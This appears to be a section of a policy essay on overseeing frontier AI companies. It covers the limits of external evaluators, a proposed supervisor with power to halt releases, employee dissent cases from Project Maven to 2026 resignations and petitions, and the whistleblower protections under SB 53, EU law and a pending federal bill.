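Investigators need enough time as well as access. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. It had so much material to read that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to its report as quoted by Mother Jones. Six people working for four months should be able to read much more themselves.

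No evaluator at either company is known to have the right to stop anything. In practice they can ask, warn and publish. Publishing may delay a launch if the company fears the embarrassment, but the company can also go ahead and answer the criticism later. Unlike executives, evaluators have nothing to withhold that the company needs in order to continue, and the company can withhold information from them.

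Rosenbacke and colleagues think this makes Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision misleading. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay, follows known steps from asking a question to issuing an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. They propose that companies pay into a common fund for supervisors, who could stop training runs above a certain size, releases of models above a certain capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. One person would hold this power, and the company could not dismiss that person.

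All three stops work by withholding, so they don't depend on the goodwill of the company's engineers. A supervisor could keep a model off the market just as an executive can, even if the executives wanted to release it. But supervisors would be no better than executives at making people test carefully or speak candidly. METR's 14 October proposal that developers allow private interviews with their staff may be more useful for that, because an evaluator who speaks to an employee alone can learn what her managers left out.

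Giving evaluators the power to halt a training run could make companies less candid with them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his superior to choose something he dislikes gains by keeping quiet. Companies already bargain hard over access when evaluators can only publish. If an awkward answer could lead to a halt, managers would have more reason to limit what evaluators see, and employees might hesitate to mention doubts. A contract could reduce this by giving evaluators a fixed right to information and treating a refusal to provide it as grounds for a halt.

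Evaluators also cannot yet examine how OpenAI decides on releases. According to thezvi, Transluce hopes to do so in a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, when it expects information on how test results affect release decisions. Its assessors might find out, for example, whether anyone has ever changed a launch date because of a bad result. OpenAI has said only that it intends to hold this assessment, so it could still cancel.

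A supervisor with strong powers has to be willing to use them. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it never used the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor who stopped a leading AI model would face angry investors, and perhaps a government that wanted to stay ahead of China. Most of the people she protected would never know what she had prevented.

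## Dissent: resignation, protest and disclosure

A supervisor with the power to stop a model still needs to know which model to worry about, and employees are the people most likely to know. An employee whose managers have ignored a concern can keep arguing, sign a petition, resign, go to the authorities or call a journalist. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, explains how leaving an organisation can either strengthen or weaken the efforts of people who want to change it.

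### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman called leaving "exit" and trying to change things "voice". He began by asking why Nigeria's railways gave poor service despite competition from lorries, which economists would normally expect to force an improvement. The railway was under little pressure to improve because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries, and it could cover its losses with public money.

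Managers take an employee with good outside options more seriously because he could leave, but he also has less reason to spend months arguing with them. Hirschman thought an organisation recovers best when some people leave promptly, which warns it, and others stay long enough to give it time to improve. Departures work as a warning only if the organisation loses something it needs.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer keeps its staff at 1,000 and that 100 of them are willing to object to a dangerous launch. Each year 30% of these critics leave, compared with 10% of everyone else, and 5% of new recruits are critics. After three years only about 47 critics remain, even if the company dismisses or silences no one. To keep the number at 100, the company would have to fill a quarter of its vacancies with critics.

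Loyalty delays resignations, because people attached to an organisation will raise objections internally before leaving. A loyal employee's threat to resign can also carry more weight than one from a colleague who changes jobs every year. But managers can ignore a loyal employee if they know he will never leave.

Hirschman also described organisations whose harm reaches people after they leave. A researcher who resigns over a dangerous model, for example, can still be harmed by it. He may reasonably stay if his departure would make things worse, but Hirschman warned that this reason for staying seems stronger as the organisation gets worse. He was thinking partly of American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could therefore discount them.

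In Hirschman's original theory, exit mostly weakens voice. He revised this in a 1993 article on East Germany, where seeing thousands of people leave in 1989 helped prompt others to protest. A resignation can similarly encourage colleagues to speak up if they notice it and learn the reason.

### Audiences, costs and legal standing

Employees can combine the forms of dissent in the table, but each has a different audience and a different risk.

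| Form | Audience | Main cost to the employee | Standing in American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private objection | Managers and colleagues | Time, goodwill, perhaps promotion | Protected if it reports a breach of law; otherwise mostly up to the employer |
| Collective petition | Executives, often also the public | Shared among the signatories | Protected if it concerns pay or working conditions; doubtful if it concerns products |
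| Public resignation | The public and former colleagues | Salary, unvested equity, access to information | Lawful, but duties of confidentiality continue |
| Lawful whistleblowing | Officials or managers whom a statute names | Suspicion and legal expense, even with protection | Protected if the employee, subject and recipient all fit the statute |
| Leaking | Journalists or other outsiders | Dismissal and possibly a lawsuit | Usually a breach of contract, with little protection |

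Disclosing the same document can be whistleblowing or leaking, depending on who receives it. A 2016 federal law gives employees immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but not if they give it to a newspaper for the same reason.

### Google staff and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to end the company's part in it. The number later passed 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Within a week Pichai published a set of AI principles that included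 a promise not to build weapons.

There is good evidence that the staff caused the first of these decisions, because Greene reportedly told them that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The concession was also fairly cheap, since the contract was reportedly worth about $15 million at first, although executives hoped it would grow. Hirschman's theory fits the case well, because a few people left while thousands who could easily have found work elsewhere stayed and objected.

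The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025 Google removed the promise on weapons from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Staff had no veto over the removal. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and senior executive James Manyika cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead in it.

Google also became less tolerant of protest in the meantime. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees over sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel's government that it shared with Amazon. The comparison with Maven is imperfect, because occupying an office is more disruptive than signing a letter. But Google also kept the Nimbus contract, which was far larger than Maven.

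### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter on AI companies' confidentiality agreements. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic. The Hill reported that six stayed anonymous. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

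They asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not use agreements to stop staff from criticising it over risks. It would set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It would support open criticism. It would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information public after other channels had failed, provided they revealed no more than necessary.

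Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the June letter, had already risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI dropped that agreement in May, after press coverage, so the letter can't have caused the change.

The letter may have had more influence on legislation. Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025. The committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* justifies the bill by citing restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which the signatories had also complained about. But journalists had exposed OpenAI's agreements before the letter appeared, and other whistleblowers complained about them to the Securities and Exchange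 Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, that summer. The thirteen signatories probably helped keep attention on the issue, but it is hard to credit them with more than that.

### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees responded with a joint letter. They thought officials were playing the companies off against one another. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A petition is useful here because a worried employee at one company can't otherwise tell whether employees at rival companies would refuse too.

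OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned on 7 March. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". She called her resignation a matter of principle and praised her colleagues. OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

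Altman had changed the agreement a few days before Kalinowski left. He conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced stronger wording on domestic surveillance. Criticism from staff, customers and the public may have prompted the change, but her resignation came too late to do so, and no further change is known to have followed it. Outsiders learned from her departure that a senior manager thought the process had been rushed, but she could no longer take part in the next such discussion.

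### Pacing the Frontier

The petition of July 2026 had far more signatures than the "Right to Warn" letter, but it was much less clearly an act of dissent. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the public list on 28 July, the day it appeared, when it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A later count reached 1,386, and the researchers OpenAI had dismissed said 394 signatories were from OpenAI.

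The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party able to verify it.

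Their employers largely agreed. Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An employee who signs a statement that her employer helped to shape takes little risk and puts little pressure on the company's leaders.

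Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted privacy or worked at a company that had not endorsed the text. Others may have doubted that current executives' approval would still protect them a year later.

The letter's cautious wording won support but made it less clear what signatories wanted. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi says that distinguishing between preparing to intervene and intervening now let people who thought it too early for a slowdown sign. The comments that 70 signatories added show how much their views differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". We can't assume that everyone else who signed supports a halt.

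OpenAI paused some training that summer, but Altman attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which the company had disclosed a week before the petition. The break-in probably also led many people to sign. The signatories had addressed their request to the government, which was not persuaded on the main point. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause."

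### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, his second departure from an AI developer in one year. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He found Anthropic's efforts sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless the government intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

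When worried researchers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI loses critics it may need more than Anthropic does, much as Nigeria's railways lost theirs. Coxon came to think the fault lay in the race between companies. Joining another competitor would have achieved nothing, so he left with a public statement. In a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he also addressed the colleagues who stayed, asking whether researchers should keep their heads down because the technology was coming anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

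Coxon had the clearest effect on one of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. Hubinger publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, but added that the company was trying its best. Hubinger might have said this anyway, but he was plainly answering Coxon.

The political effects are harder to establish. Within a week senators were debating whether to make AI companies prove that they take reasonable precautions, and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) linked the growing alarm to Coxon's departure. But industry leaders also called for a slower pace that weekend, and the summer's break-ins had already worried politicians for two months. Any effect Coxon had didn't last long enough to produce a law. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to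 Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

### Whether to leave, stay quiet or speak

People who work on AI safety disagree about what a worried employee should do. The case for staying is strongest at a company with few other worried employees. If ten employees are trying to get a careless developer to monitor its models, losing one matters a lot, whereas going from 1,000 concerned staff to 1,100 at Anthropic would matter less. People who left OpenAI and other companies often did so because the work had become unpleasant or they expected to do better research elsewhere, not mainly in protest, though several used their departures to criticise the company.

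Critics of staying reply that a developer benefits from safety researchers' reputations as well as their research. Politicians may assume that these people would not work there if the situation were so bad. A researcher could also be wrong about her influence, and she will find it hard to admit this while her pay depends on staying. Hirschman's trap makes this mistake easier to make, because each new danger looks like another reason to stay.

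Some employees who stay prefer to keep their strongest views inside the company. One argument for this is that famous scientists have already warned the public about extinction, so a few dozen more people speaking out would change little and would lose influence by doing it. A memo to colleagues may persuade more of the people who matter. Large companies also control who gives interviews, and a researcher who says on a podcast that the whole industry should stop may not get permission for another interview. This is a milder penalty than dismissal, but it tends to mean that the employees who speak publicly are the more optimistic ones.

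The opposing argument is that outsiders judge the danger partly by how insiders behave. If everyone inside keeps quiet because they think a public warning would change nothing, politicians see no alarm and do nothing, which seems to confirm that warnings are useless. People who hold this view think employees can speak up without campaigning. An alignment researcher could mention in an interview that she would prefer a global halt, then go back to discussing her work. Some would add that if her employer forbids even that, she should resign and say why.

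Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks public pressure has achieved a lot for the modest effort behind it, partly because executives fear that staff will conclude they work for "the bad guys". His latest example is a draft federal bill, privately circulated by Anthropic, that would have limited the states' power over AI. After heavy criticism, Amodei admitted the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft. Wiblin thought the promised changes were too small and urged Anthropic's staff to keep objecting. The case partly supports his view, because critics won a promise of changes, but not to the provision he cared about most.

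The arguments for speaking out while employed seem stronger overall than those for staying silent, at least when an employee only needs to state an opinion. Hubinger gave away no secrets and kept his job and his access. The risk differs between companies and can change quickly, and OpenAI's staff may judge it higher since the dismissals of October 2026. If an employee needs to disclose confidential facts to make her point, the decision depends mostly on the law.

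### What the law protects

No American statute protects every employee who reports a dangerous AI model. California's SB 53, which has applied to frontier developers since January 2026, comes closest. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add federal protection in the United States, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* summarises whom an employee could tell under the bill and what they could recover.

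| | Who is covered | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague able to investigate or correct the problem | Court orders, including temporary ones, and legal fees |
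| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Ban on retaliation, interim relief, compensation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | A security vulnerability, a breach of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to a specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department or a superior | Reinstatement and double back pay |

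SB 53's first limit is that it protects only employees in certain jobs. An evaluator is covered, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not be, even though he could know as much about a training run. Contractors aren't covered. Other California law protects any employee who reports conduct she reasonably believes is illegal, so the gap matters most when a pretraining researcher sees a danger that breaks no law.

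The second limit is the size of the danger. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and told the government. Under this definition, the employee would have needed reason to expect something much worse than a break-in to one company's servers.

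But she might have had another route, which Sayidali and colleagues don't discuss. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and protects covered employees who report a breach of the law. If OpenAI had broken a clear promise in its framework, she could have reported that, however small the expected damage. A precise framework therefore protects employees better than a vague one. If a company has promised only that it "may consider" pausing, its staff will struggle to show that it broke the promise.

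An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden on the company would help the employee in disputes over motive like those at OpenAI. It doesn't help someone who spoke to an outside evaluator, because such private organisations are not among the recipients the law covers.

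European law covers more people and lets a worker go public if she has reported a breach and got no adequate response, normally within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The EU's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports through an online tool. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but would probably find it hard to enforce European employment protection against an American employer. DeepMind's London staff are under British law, which protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened, and doesn't cap their compensation if they are dismissed for it.

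When Anthropic listed on the stock market, its employees gained a further protection, which those at Google and Meta already had. Federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against staff who report what they reasonably believe is fraud on shareholders. The law would protect an employee who reported managers for lying to investors about a safety test, but not one who reported them for releasing a dangerous model after telling investors the truth about it.

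Grassley's bill would fill some of these gaps, since it would cover contractors and wouldn't require the reported danger to be likely to cause 50 casualties. But whistleblowers would get no financial reward, unlike those who report securities fraud to the SEC. In June Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

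Congress could also reduce whistleblower protection. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would replace state laws on frontier safety in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress overrode all of California's SB 53 before passing its own whistleblower law, evaluators in the state would lose the only protection written specifically for their jobs.

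### Companies' own channels

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors about such reports at least once a quarter. Companies' published policies differ mainly in what they add to these minimum requirements.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lets employees report to a manager, human resources, the legal department or an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation for good-faith reports. Its Preparedness Framework lets them report suspected breaches of the framework the same way. Anthropic tied its procedure more closely to safety decisions. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic also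 promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

Google relies mostly on a company-wide code of conduct, with a helpline and a ban on retaliation. This suits a complaint about bribery, but an evaluator worried about a model may reach someone who can't judge her evidence. SpaceXAI stated in its 2025 risk framework that employees could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, but gave little detail about how to report them internally.

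Anthropic's 2024 promise met the "Right to Warn" signatories' first request most directly. None of these policies grants their last request, for permission to publish confidential information if other routes fail. Companies have a fair reason to refuse, because an employee could misjudge the danger and reveal a valuable design or a method of attack. The independent expert body that the thirteen signatories wanted would reduce this problem by giving employees someone qualified to consult in private.

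### Reporting a danger and stopping a launch

A launch can go ahead even when the employee who warned about it is protected. Suppose the safety engineer in the imaginary launch makes an anonymous report eight weeks before the release date. The company must give her an update after a month and give its directors a summary within the quarter. It can meet both requirements and still release the model before any director has read her report.

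Going to the government may not be faster. California's attorney general can investigate and seek penalties under SB 53, but the law doesn't give him a general power to block a release. Employees may also be unable to refuse the work. US workplace safety law protects some workers who refuse a task that could kill or seriously injure them, but it was written for workplace hazards such as scaffolding and chemicals and doesn't cover danger to the public from a product.

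Lawmakers have considered letting officials stop models. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Wiblin describes it, the commerce secretary would personally have to ask a single federal court in Washington to halt a training run. The government would have to prove that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and the order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin sympathises with Anthropic's fear of giving a hostile administration too much discretion, but thinks state attorneys general should be able to go to the same court. In either version, an employee's report would be evidence, and an official and a judge would decide how to act on it.

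Staff could also use their bargaining strength to win an elected representative on the board or a works council that executives must consult, as Brookings suggests. The representative would have only one vote, which couldn't stop a launch that the other directors supported. Executives could overrule the works council after consulting it, unless its agreement with the company gave it a veto.

A company has good reason not to give every employee a veto. If each of 4,000 employees had a one-in-a-thousand chance of blocking a given launch by mistake or out of self-interest, the chance that at least one would do so is 98%, compared with 2% if only 20 designated people had a veto. The company could still let any employee file a report and hold the launch until one of the 20 had answered it in writing.
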